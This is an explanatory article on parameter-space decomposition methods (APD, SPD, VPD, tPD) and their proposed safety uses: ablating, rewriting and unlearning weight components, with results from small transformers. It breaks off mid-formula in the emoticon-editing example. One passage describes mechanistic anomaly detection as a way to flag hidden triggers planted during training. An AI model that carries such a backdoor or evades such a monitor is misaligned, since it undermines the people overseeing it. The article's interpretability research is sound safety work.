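# Safety applications of parameter-space decomposition

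## What is a weight component, and what could it do for AI safety?

Parameter-space decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, into many small parts that add up to the original weights. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Ideally each part does one recognisable job, such as helping to close a bracket or continue a German sentence, and does not affect the output when that job isn't needed. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first of these methods in January 2025. Much of the work since then has come from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

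If a model's dangerous knowledge sat in a few weight components, someone could remove them and leave the rest of the model alone. This only works if the components match how the model's own computation is divided. So far, most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 100 million parameters, which are tiny by present standards.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which differ from one text to the next. Each layer multiplies the activations it receives by matrices, which are grids of numbers. The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights, which stay the same for every text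 once training ends.

A chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single multiplication, which limits what a model can compute, so layers also apply nonlinear functions. The simplest, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately by applying one matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix.

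Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a new skill or style, and can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original matrices and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the smallest possible LoRA has 1,536 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has 589,824. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen ability. People often attempt it by fine-tuning, but it is hard to avoid off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour on inputs that the change wasn't meant to affect.

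Work in this area often uses two measures, cross-entropy and KL divergence. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. It is measured in nats. A model that always gave the true token a probability of 1 would score zero, and higher scores are worse. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,277 would score 10.83 nats. KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's, regardless of which token is correct. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. Someone who has tried to remove a model's knowledge of German would hope to see cross-entropy rise on German text and KL divergence from the original model stay near zero on all other text.

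### Splitting a matrix into parts

A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind there is, short of a matrix of zeros. Two vectors, U and V, fix the whole grid: the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in U times the j-th number in V. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call such a matrix a subcomponent. They write each weight matrix W of the network under study, the target model, as a sum of C subcomponents and a remainder:

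W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

When an activation vector x reaches the matrix, each subcomponent computes the dot product of V and x, a single number that measures how well the input matches V. It then adds that multiple of U to the output, so it can only change the output along U. V is called the subcomponent's read direction and U its write direction. The last term, the Δ component, is what remains of W after subtracting the learned subcomponents. Training keeps it small, and the method treats it as something the model should never need.

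A mechanism in the model may need more than one subcomponent, because it might involve several matrices or a transformation that a rank-one matrix can't express, such as a rotation. A component is a group of subcomponents that act together as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues built a procedure for finding such groups but seldom used it, since they could already make sense of most subcomponents individually.

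The equation alone doesn't determine the parts, because the same matrix can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways. Singular value decomposition, the standard method, gives one such split, with read directions at right angles to each other and no more parts than the rank of the matrix. Parameter decomposition allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns because networks seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, by giving the concepts directions that overlap a little. This is called superposition. The method chooses among the possible splits based on four properties.

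The parts must sum to the original weights, and the Δ component guarantees that they do. This requirement rules out a decomposition that reproduces the model's outputs using different weights.

Few parts should be necessary on any one input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing that fact from the weights should not hurt the prediction on a prompt where it is irrelevant.

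Removing the unnecessary parts in any combination, wholly or partly, must also leave the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues call this requirement mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose two parts push the output equally hard in opposite directions. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one alone changes the output. Both could be classed as unnecessary if we only tested removing all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once, but under mechanistic faithfulness both are necessary.

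Finally, each part should be simple. Otherwise the entire network would qualify as one component, and the decomposition would explain nothing. Restricting the parts to rank one mostly ensures simplicity, but a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when the input's dot product with its read direction was positive and something else when it was negative. They therefore added a penalty on subcomponents that are necessary on many inputs, which encourages them to split in two.

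### A worked example

Suppose a ReLU follows a 3×2 matrix whose rows are unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). One natural split gives each row its own part. That part has the row as its read direction and writes only to the corresponding output. The parts sum exactly to the matrix, and there are three of them even though the matrix has rank two.

If the input is the first row, (1, 0), the matrix turns it into (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns that into (1, 0, 0). The table shows the effect of removing various parts.

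| Ablation | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Half of part 2 | (1, −0.25, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| All of part 2 | (1, 0, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Parts 2 and 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Part 1 | (0, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

Part 2 responds to this input with a match of −0.5 and writes that number to the second output. The ReLU then sets that number to zero, so removing all or any fraction of part 2 doesn't change the result. The same is true of part 3, alone or together with part 2, so only part 1 matters for this input.

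Bushnaq and colleagues use two quantities. Subcomponent activation is the strength of the match between the input and the read direction, multiplied by the length of U so that different subcomponents are comparable. Computing it requires only a single layer. Causal importance is a value between 0 and 1 for whether the final output needs the subcomponent at a given token, and it depends on everything that happens downstream. On the input (1, 0), part 2 has an activation of −0.5 and a causal importance of 0.

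How strongly a part activates and how much the output depends on it can differ even more than that. For the input (0.5, 0.866), which points directly away from the third row, the matrix gives (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the ReLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Part 3 now has the largest activation in magnitude, but it is the only part that can be removed without changing the output. Anyone who wants to raise an alarm when a suspicious part "fires" has to decide whether that means the part activates strongly or the output depends on it.

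The example also shows why a decomposition with more parts can be better. Splitting the matrix by columns gives only two parts. The input (1, 0) needs one of them, but inputs equal to the second or third row need both, so the average number of parts needed over the three inputs is five thirds. Splitting by rows gives more parts, but each input needs only one.

A decomposition method has to find such a split on its own. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested this on a similar toy network that compresses five input features into two dimensions. They allowed their method up to 20 subcomponents for the compression matrix. It used five, one for each feature, each aligned with the matching column of the true weights, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

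### From APD to VPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much every component contributed to the output, kept the top few, and trained those to reproduce the output by themselves. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but with some errors and much tuning of settings. Each APD component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took up as much memory as a hundred networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), introduced in June 2025, reduced memory use by switching to rank-one subcomponents, and it replaced the gradient estimates with a trained predictor of causal importance. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers and tried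 it on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) followed in May 2026 and was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model, though a small one. Its main additions are the frequency penalty, which discourages parts that combine two functions, and a stricter test of which parts the model can do without.

That test uses masks, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply subcomponents. A mask of 1 leaves a subcomponent intact, 0 removes it, and anything in between removes it partly. At each token, the predictor assigns every subcomponent a causal importance g, and the test may then set that subcomponent's mask anywhere from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 must therefore stay intact, while one with g = 0 can be ablated by any amount. Training runs the model with the masked weights and penalises the KL divergence between its predictions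 and the target model's. A separate penalty pushes every g towards zero. This trains the predictor to mark as many subcomponents as possible as dispensable, while the KL penalty rises if ablating them moves the predictions away from the target model's.

There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so SPD draws them at random. This is enough to defeat a simple way of cheating that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in the VPD paper. Each training text gets an invented part that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, and this part is declared the only necessary one. One more part, supposedly never necessary, absorbs the difference so that the total still equals the original weights. The result is a lookup table with no information about how the model computes anything, though it looks like an excellent decomposition because each input has only one active part. It fails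 under random masks because they keep switching on parts that belong to other texts, which ruins the output.

Random draws have a weakness of their own. With thousands of masks varying independently, a draw is unlikely to land on the rare combination that does serious harm. VPD keeps the random draws and adds a deliberate search. The search adjusts the masks step by step in whichever direction increases the KL divergence, within the permitted ranges, until it has a combination that is bad for the model. Training then has to reduce the damage there too. VPD's full training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

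- the KL divergence under the adversarial masks;
- the KL divergence under the random masks;
- the sum of all causal importances, each raised to a power p;
- the penalty on subcomponents that are necessary too often;
- the size of the Δ component.

The adversarial term is probably the most important of the five for safety work, because a researcher who deletes one suspicious part and keeps everything else is performing one of these partial ablations. A decomposition that had passed only the test of removing all the idle parts together would give no assurance about that edit. VPD's protection is incomplete, since a longer search than the one used in training still finds combinations that break the model.

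### How many parts a small language model has

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has about 67 million parameters, and VPD decomposed only the roughly 28 million outside the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into vectors and back. These 28 million parameters form 24 matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer. The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and about a quarter of them are in use in the finished decomposition, meaning that each has an average causal importance above one in a million.

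| Layer | Subcomponent slots | In use | Needed per token, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

At a typical token, the model needs about 2% of the parts in use, but some parts are needed far more often than others. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the attention block is active on the word "it" and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Two others in the same block, which together direct the model's attention to the most recent tokens, are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of all tokens. Removing either of these would disturb nearly everything the model does, while removing a more specialized part might go unnoticed in most texts.

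To check whether the figure of 10,000 merely reflects how many slots they provided, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 throughout, by a slightly different count that includes any subcomponent active at least once in a million tokens. Activation-based methods split the same model into more and finer pieces when given a larger dictionary, a problem known as feature splitting. The transcoders tested for comparison, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP with sparsely active units, used more units almost in proportion to the number available. The stable count is decent evidence that VPD is picking up something about the model, though it does not show that each part is a true mechanism.

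### What the parts might be good for

Braun and colleagues ended the APD paper with a short list of safety uses they hoped for, when the method still worked only on toy models. Later papers have added to the list, and there are now five main proposals.

The most direct safety application is ablation, which means finding the part responsible for an unwanted behaviour and switching it off. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* does this with less compute, using a targeted variant of parameter-space decomposition, tPD, that looks only for the parts the network uses on chosen inputs.

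A researcher could also edit a subcomponent to give it a new effect. The read direction determines what triggers the subcomponent and the write direction determines what it does, so the researcher could keep the read direction and replace the write direction. This would require no training, provided that the subcomponent does only what its label suggests.

A third proposal is to make a model unlearn a whole capability, such as knowledge of a dangerous branch of biology, by subtracting the components behind it. This is harder than switching off one behaviour, because a capability may depend on many components, some of which the model also needs for harmless work.

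Braun and colleagues also mention mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't change the model. A monitor records which parts the model normally uses for a given kind of task and flags cases where the model produces an ordinary-looking answer using an unusual set of parts. For instance, a hidden trigger planted during training might activate parts that ordinary requests don't use.

The last proposal concerns fine-tuning, which currently changes millions of weights in ways that are hard to inspect. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update in terms of the model's existing subcomponents. An auditor could then see whether an update strengthened or weakened particular subcomponents, or added something the original model did not contain. Alternatively, one could decompose the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the original's.

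Weights may serve these purposes better than activations, which most interpretability research studies, for two reasons. The first is practical. Editing and unlearning produce a changed set of weights, so a mechanism already described as a piece of the weights can be subtracted or altered directly, whereas a pattern in the activations doesn't show which weights produce it. The second is that activations carry structure from the data as well as from the model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical model with two inputs that always happen to fall on a complicated curve. If the model treats the inputs as unrelated, the curve plays no role in its computation, but anyone who studied its activations would find the curve and might take it for something the model had learned. A co-author conceded in the comments that the argument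 was not conclusive. Another commenter objected that we can learn nothing about safety from weights until we know what the inputs stand for. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) add in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone don't determine which of the many possible splits the model uses, and their own method ties every part to a feature of the activations. VPD also relies on more than weights, despite its name. Its predictor of causal importance takes the target model's activations as input, and training tests the parts only on text that the researchers supply.

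## Can one mechanism be switched off without harming the rest of the model?

Ablating a subcomponent subtracts (V·x)U from its matrix's output. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this does no harm when the input has no component along the read direction, so that V·x is zero, or when later layers either cancel the change, as the ReLU did in the worked example, or don't respond to it. The post concludes that someone could zero out the parts a model uses for making bioweapons and preserve its behaviour on every other task. Someone could also build a narrow model from only the parts needed for one task.

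The first plan works only if the model does not use the bioweapons parts for any other task. An experimenter therefore has to measure how much switching them off weakens the unwanted behaviour and how much it harms everything else. The second measurement is much harder because there are so many other behaviours to check. The published experiments differ mainly in how thoroughly they checked these.

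### Two athletes in GPT-2-small

Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2-small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model predicts the last word of both correctly. Christensen and Smith allowed 768 subcomponents per matrix, but only 96 were active on these sentences in the finished decomposition.

A decomposition trained on only two sentences can easily misrepresent the original model. Most of the model is idle on those sentences, so training can use the idle space to build a new and simpler mechanism, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" straight to the output. To counter this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of layers with their decomposed versions at each training step and left the other layers unchanged. An invented mechanism is then absent whenever its layer isn't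 replaced, and it may clash with the original layers around it when it is present.

They made their edits in the original model. For each subcomponent they wanted to suppress, they scaled the write and read directions to length one, which gives û and v̂, and changed the weight matrix like this:

W ← W − Σₖ (ûₖᵀ W v̂ₖ) ûₖ v̂ₖᵀ

The sum runs over the directions to suppress. The number in brackets measures how strongly the original matrix turns an input along v̂ into an output along û, and when there is only one direction, the edit sets that number to exactly zero. This is close to subtracting the subcomponent, but overlap with other subcomponents can change how much is removed. Suppose the matrix contains a second subcomponent of equal strength, with a cosine similarity to the first of 0.5 between their write directions and 0.4 between their read directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors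 that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The edit then removes 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the first subcomponent, which takes away a little of what the second one does.

Three subcomponents stood out, all in the MLP of the first layer (layer 0). Two were active only on Bryant's name, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only at "Woods". Suppressing the "Woods" direction substantially reduced the probability of "golf". For Bryant, the largest reduction came from suppressing both directions. Christensen and Smith think this is because "Kobe" by itself suggests basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

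The edits were checked for side effects on 100 short statements of fact written by GPT-5, such as "The Sahara Desert is in Africa". They affected the intended sentence much more than unrelated ones. The edited model also still answered "Tiger Woods" to a prompt about the most famous athlete in golf. The edit had weakened the link from the athlete to the sport without breaking the link from the sport to the athlete.

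A hundred simple sentences test very little of what a language model does, and most of them have nothing to do with golf or basketball. Prompting the edited model for Woods's birthplace, or for the sport other golfers play, would reveal more. The edits act on the athlete's name in the first MLP, when GPT-2 has barely begun to process it. They might weaken everything the model associates with the name, and the reverse prompt about golf would not detect that because it doesn't contain the name.

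Christensen and Smith ran into a related ambiguity when they looked for where GPT-2 stores these facts. They used causal tracing, an older technique that corrupts the input and then restores one internal activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. This identified every MLP from layer 0 to layer 5. They then zeroed out whole MLPs one at a time on the Bryant prompt, and found that GPT-2 still predicted "basketball" without the MLP where editing the fact worked best. So an edit may work somewhere other than where the model stores the fact. Zeroing out the MLP in layer 0 did reduce the probability of "basketball" to zero, but they note that this proves nothing, because GPT-2 stops working altogether without that MLP.

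### A closing bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues had better subcomponents to work with, because VPD had decomposed their four-layer model on general text and under adversarial masks. Given the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. They looked for a small set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction even when an adversarial search ablates the others, and found one with 158 members. Most of these seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols. The two with the strongest direct contribution to the ">" prediction are in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3.

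| Subcomponents removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| The one in the layer 2 MLP | 0.243 |
| The one in the layer 3 MLP | 0.158 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Attention outputs in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs in layer 2 | 0.020 |
| Attention outputs in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |

With the two MLP subcomponents removed, the model shifts probability to other symbols, such as ")". It still treats a bracket as open but no longer favors the right kind, which is the sort of narrow failure one would hope for. Neither subcomponent seems to compensate for the loss of the other. Removing them separately lowers the log-odds by 1.32 and 1.86, and removing both lowers it by 3.22, close to the sum of 3.18. This is only one prompt, so the match could be a coincidence.

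The last three rows of the table concern the matrices that attention blocks use to write their results. Removing the relevant subcomponents in layer 1 at the position of "v" lowers the probability of ">" even further, but less cleanly, and the most likely next token becomes the end-of-document marker. In layer 3, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove all but one of these subcomponents with little effect, but removing the last one as well essentially destroyed the prediction. They suspect that it merely sets the typical size of the activations, which many later parts of the model depend on.

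As the layer 3 case shows, a large drop in a behaviour after ablation is weak evidence of having found its mechanism, because removing a part that everything depends on produces the same drop. Only a test on other text can distinguish the two cases, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not report one for the bracket subcomponents. Their results show that the prediction of ">" depends on the two MLP parts, but not whether other predictions do too.

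### Decomposing a model for chosen inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method, tPD, discourages side effects during training by penalising the parts it finds when they interfere with anything outside the chosen inputs.

Running an ordinary decomposition on the chosen inputs alone would be simpler, but it would not determine how the parts act on other inputs. Take a subcomponent UVᵀ with read direction V, and let n be any vector orthogonal to all the activations x that the chosen inputs produce at that matrix. On those inputs, (V + n)·x equals V·x, so replacing V with V + n makes no difference. On other inputs, the replacement changes the dot product by n·x, which could be large. Training could therefore produce V + n instead of V, and ablating the part would then remove U(V + n)ᵀ, with unpredictable effects on other text.

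Narrow data constrains a matrix very little. Two prompts of three tokens each give a matrix at most six different inputs. If each input has 768 numbers, the data leaves at least 762 independent input directions unconstrained.

Vigouroux and Sharkey show the problem in a toy network that compresses five input features into two dimensions, passes them through a second matrix unchanged, and expands them again. They ran a decomposition with feature 2 as the only input. It found the correct weights for feature 2 but filled in arbitrary values for the other four. It also produced many unused subcomponents with nonzero weights.

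tPD avoids this by training on two streams of data, the target data and ordinary text. In the masked model, each weight matrix is

W′ = Σᵢ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + m_Δ(W − Σᵢ UᵢVᵢᵀ)

where the last bracket is the Δ component and each m is a mask. Training then works as follows.

1. Each step uses one batch of target data and an equally large batch of non-target text from the model's original training data.
2. Unlike in VPD, the Δ component may be as large as necessary, because it holds every mechanism that the target data doesn't use.
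3. On the target batch, an adversarial search ablates Δ by anything from 0 to 100%, and ablates the subcomponents as far as their causal importances allow. The output has to stay the same, so the subcomponents must contain everything the model needs for the target data.
4. On the non-target batch, Δ stays fully switched on, while the subcomponents' masks vary at random within their permitted ranges. Again the output has to stay the same.
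5. The penalty on causal importance applies to both batches, with double weight on the non-target one. Δ is exempt.

The last two steps deal with the stray vector n. A subcomponent that reads V + n will respond needlessly to ordinary text. If the predictor of causal importance marks the subcomponent as dispensable there, random ablation disturbs the output, and if it marks it as necessary, the penalty rises. Training can avoid both problems by dropping n. Mechanisms that the model uses only on other text end up in Δ, where they add nothing to the training loss.

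On the toy network with feature 2 as the target, tPD found one subcomponent per matrix. The subcomponents in the first and last matrices resembled those found by decomposing the network on all the data. In the middle matrix, which just passes its two dimensions along, tPD found only the slice that feature 2 uses. With three features as the target, it found the whole matrix. An edit based on tPD can therefore be too narrow if the target data doesn't cover all the ways the model uses a mechanism. In a larger toy network with 100 features, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three and recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms, with no spurious activity on other inputs.

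Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so the language-model test could only check whether separate runs of tPD agree. It used the four-layer model from the VPD paper and the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which open many Python programs and nearly always continue with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different random starting points found very similar read directions. The write directions were somewhat less similar, mainly in the matrices that decide where attention goes.

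They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint one, 18 matched a part found for numpy alone, 19 matched a part found for pandas alone, and 32 seem to serve both prompts. The other eight had no strong match.

Despite this consistency, the 77 subcomponents may not be the model's basic parts. On the same two prompts, the VPD decomposition has 1,708 active subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that tPD can merge two subcomponents into one if they always act together, at constant strength, on the target data. With so little target data, a great many subcomponents meet this condition. A part found in this way may combine pieces of several mechanisms that the model uses separately on other text.

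### Erasing "np" and "pd"

For the erasure itself, Vigouroux and Sharkey moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, about the size of GPT-2-small. With the same two prompts as the target, tPD found 248 subcomponents. They removed each one in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed on each prompt. Some subcomponents affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both. Every subcomponent affected at least one prompt, because tPD would have left any part that affected neither in Δ.

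They measured side effects on more than 100,000 tokens of general text from the Pile, excluding passages that contain the target prompts. For each subcomponent they reported the 99th percentile of the KL divergence. This is a stricter measure than the average, which can hide serious damage to a small share of tokens. Some subcomponents used for both prompts are also often active in other text. One kind is active at the start of every line, so removing it would do widespread harm.

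Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt completely suppressed "np" or "pd", while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. For a model undecided between two tokens at 50% each, a divergence of 0.01 would correspond to a shift to about 43% and 57%, which is negligible for most purposes. The same subcomponents could also be used to swap the two completions, so that the model completed numpy with "pd".

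For comparison, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a naive decomposition on the two prompts alone, without a Δ component. It also reproduced the completions correctly, but removing any of its subcomponents had heavy side effects. Since the model and prompts were the same, the training scheme must account for the difference. A decomposition can therefore reproduce a behaviour correctly without providing a way to remove it that spares the rest of the model.

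Christensen and Smith's decomposition of two sentences was also the naive kind. Their projection formula may have limited the damage, because it can only remove connections that the original matrix contains. Still, the comparison is a good reason to test on a much broader set than their hundred sentences.

The np/pd result is the cleanest removal of a behaviour with parameter decomposition so far. However, the non-target training text and the evaluation text both came from the Pile, so training had directly optimised the subcomponents not to affect the model on this kind of text. Side effects on very different text could be larger.

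The other reason, which Vigouroux and Sharkey give themselves, is that short memorised sequences are a relatively easy target, and that removing knowledge about the world will probably take more work, both in choosing the target data and in designing the edit. A three-token phrase with one correct continuation is about as self-contained as anything a model learns, whereas a fact about chemistry can come up in many wordings, languages and lines of reasoning. If the target data covers only some of these, it may lead only to the parts of the model used in those cases.

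### Parts that are enough, and parts that can go

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried tPD on an entire skill, predicting CSS, the code that sets the colours, fonts and layout of web pages. They returned to the four-layer model and used CSS files from the Pile as the target, deleting the comments to avoid bringing in mechanisms for plain English. tPD used about 7% of the computation of the full VPD decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents, of which the model needs about 90 at a typical token.

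They first kept these 1,638 parts and removed everything else, which produced the kind of narrow model imagined in the LessWrong post. On CSS, its predictions had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model's. On every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and the narrow model tended to default to a single word, such as "the" for English and "count" for Python. The match on CSS is far from perfect, but these parts clearly carry most of what the model uses for CSS and not much of what it uses for anything else.

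Deleting the 1,638 parts to remove CSS also harms the rest of the model, because many of them are active on other text too. A model needs many general-purpose parts to predict CSS. For example, it presumably relies on the parts that direct attention to the most recent tokens as much for CSS as for English.

Decomposing a skill identifies the parts of the model that the skill needs. Keeping those parts is enough to preserve the skill, but only the ones that the model needs for nothing else are safe to remove. There may not be many of these, and removing them may not destroy the skill. For numpy in the four-layer model, the needed parts include 32 shared with pandas, so anyone who wants to erase "np" and keep "pd" has to work with the 18 or so that are specific to numpy.

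Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely on the Pile as a whole, and inspected them by hand. One helps predict the hyphen after a CSS keyword. It was also active in some HTML and Python files, but only where they contained CSS snippets. Another helps predict units such as "px" and "em" after a number. A third is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, which suggests that it responds to the type of code as well as to the blank space. Subtracting any one of the three from the model worsened its predictions on CSS and did not change its predictions on other languages.

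These results are encouraging for individual behaviors. But the reported tests subtract only one subcomponent at a time, so they haven't produced a model that has lost its CSS ability and kept everything else. It isn't known how much of that ability would remain after removing every shortlisted subcomponent, and Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed some backup mechanisms.

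The gap between the two sets also appears in a single prediction. On the prompt "The princess lost", the VPD model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when the model runs on them alone. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. These six don't fully explain the prediction, because an adversarial search that can ablate the remaining subcomponents in any combination drives the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

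The six subcomponents are enough only if all the others are removed. In the full model, other subcomponents push towards other words, and it takes further subcomponents to counteract them. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned with the adversarial search, 150 subcomponents remained, and even with those, the probability was only 0.443 in the worst case they found.

Of these 150 subcomponents, 95 also appear, at the same positions, in the set for predicting "his" after "The prince lost", so deleting all 150 to stop the model from writing "her" would very likely break "his" as well. But removing just one, a subcomponent in the attention output of layer 3 that belongs to the pathway from "princess", is enough to make "his" the model's top prediction. Because a behaviour needs every part it depends on, deleting one part may be enough to remove it without harming others, provided that part does little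 else. A useful safety edit may therefore not require a full account of the mechanism, but someone has to find that part and test its removal on the behaviours most likely to share it.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports a similar problem in a Goodfire experiment on unlearning German. Most of the 16 subcomponents that ranked as German-related were about foreign languages in general, and adjusting all of them often damaged French and Spanish too. The method may be unable to separate some mechanisms. In the discussion under their announcement of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. VPD distinguishes parts by when the model needs them, and these circuits would all be needed at the same times.

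Larger models probably have such overlaps too. Cao and colleagues have trained parameter decompositions on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, which have roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters, but the clearest evidence of side effects at this scale comes from a related technique. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split MLP weights into rank-one directions and ranked them by how sensitive the model's loss is to each, averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that matter for many texts rank high, and directions that matter for only a few memorised passages rank low. The researchers removed low-ranking directions from three layers of the open model OLMo-2 7B.

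The edit reduced the model's verbatim recitation of memorised text to between 3% and 16% of its original level, while logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106%. But the model kept only 74% to 86% of its accuracy on factual questions answered from memory, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of fact, with a 78% drop on questions about who runs which company. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

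## Can a mechanism be rewritten by hand?

Ablation can only take something away. Someone might instead want a model to go on recognising a situation but respond to it differently. Rank-one parts allow this, because the read direction V can stay as it is while the write direction U changes. Replacing U with a new vector U′ turns the weight matrix W into

W′ = W + (U′ − U)Vᵀ

and changes the output for x by (V·x)(U′ − U). When V·x is zero, the edit does nothing. Ablation is the special case where U′ is zero.

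Rewriting a part can change the result on inputs where ablating it does not, because later layers may ignore the old write direction and still respond to the new one. In the earlier worked example, deleting part 3 on the input (0.5, 0.866) left the result at (0.5, 0.5, 0), although its match with that input was −1. If we redirect part 3 to the first output instead, that output falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the result becomes (0, 0.5, 0). A part with low causal importance is therefore safe to rewrite only if its activation is also close to zero wherever the edit should have no effect. VPD's training doesn't check for this, because its masks only shrink subcomponents and never redirect them.

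Rewriting mechanisms by hand is an older idea than parameter decomposition. An MLP neuron's input weights act as a read direction and its output weights as a write direction, with a nonlinear function in between. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT, an early Google language model, for the neurons behind individual facts and found about four per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. To change a fact, they subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output weights and added the new answer's.

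But a neuron is a unit of the architecture and needn't be specific to one fact. Two facts of the same type, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, so changing one fact could disturb the other. Later editing methods, including the one in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), treat MLP matrices as lookup tables for facts. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that a decomposition needs no such assumption about where or how the model stores knowledge.

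### Making every emoticon look surprised

Bushnaq and colleagues tried rewriting a subcomponent in their four-layer model so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, predicting "o" after an opening character such as ":". Colons, semicolons, equals signs and the letter X have many other uses, so the edit had to act on something the model computes from the context, not just on the character itself.

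Bushnaq and colleagues found six candidates, all in the second matrix of the layer 2 MLP. These subcomponents activate on the first characters of emoticons and little or not at all elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. They picked subcomponent 2.mlp.down:2359, which is named for its layer, matrix and number. Its label is "punctuation marks starting an emoticon", and the other five have very similar labels.

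The new write direction comes from the unembedding, the table that converts the model's final vector into a score for every token. The score for "o" is the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector u_o, so adding a positive multiple of u_o to the final vector raises the score. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced U with −αu_o/‖u_o‖. Dividing by the length ‖u_o‖ leaves only the direction, and the scale factor α controls how hard the edit pushes. The weight matrix becomes

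W′ = W − (U + αu_o/‖u_o‖)Vᵀ

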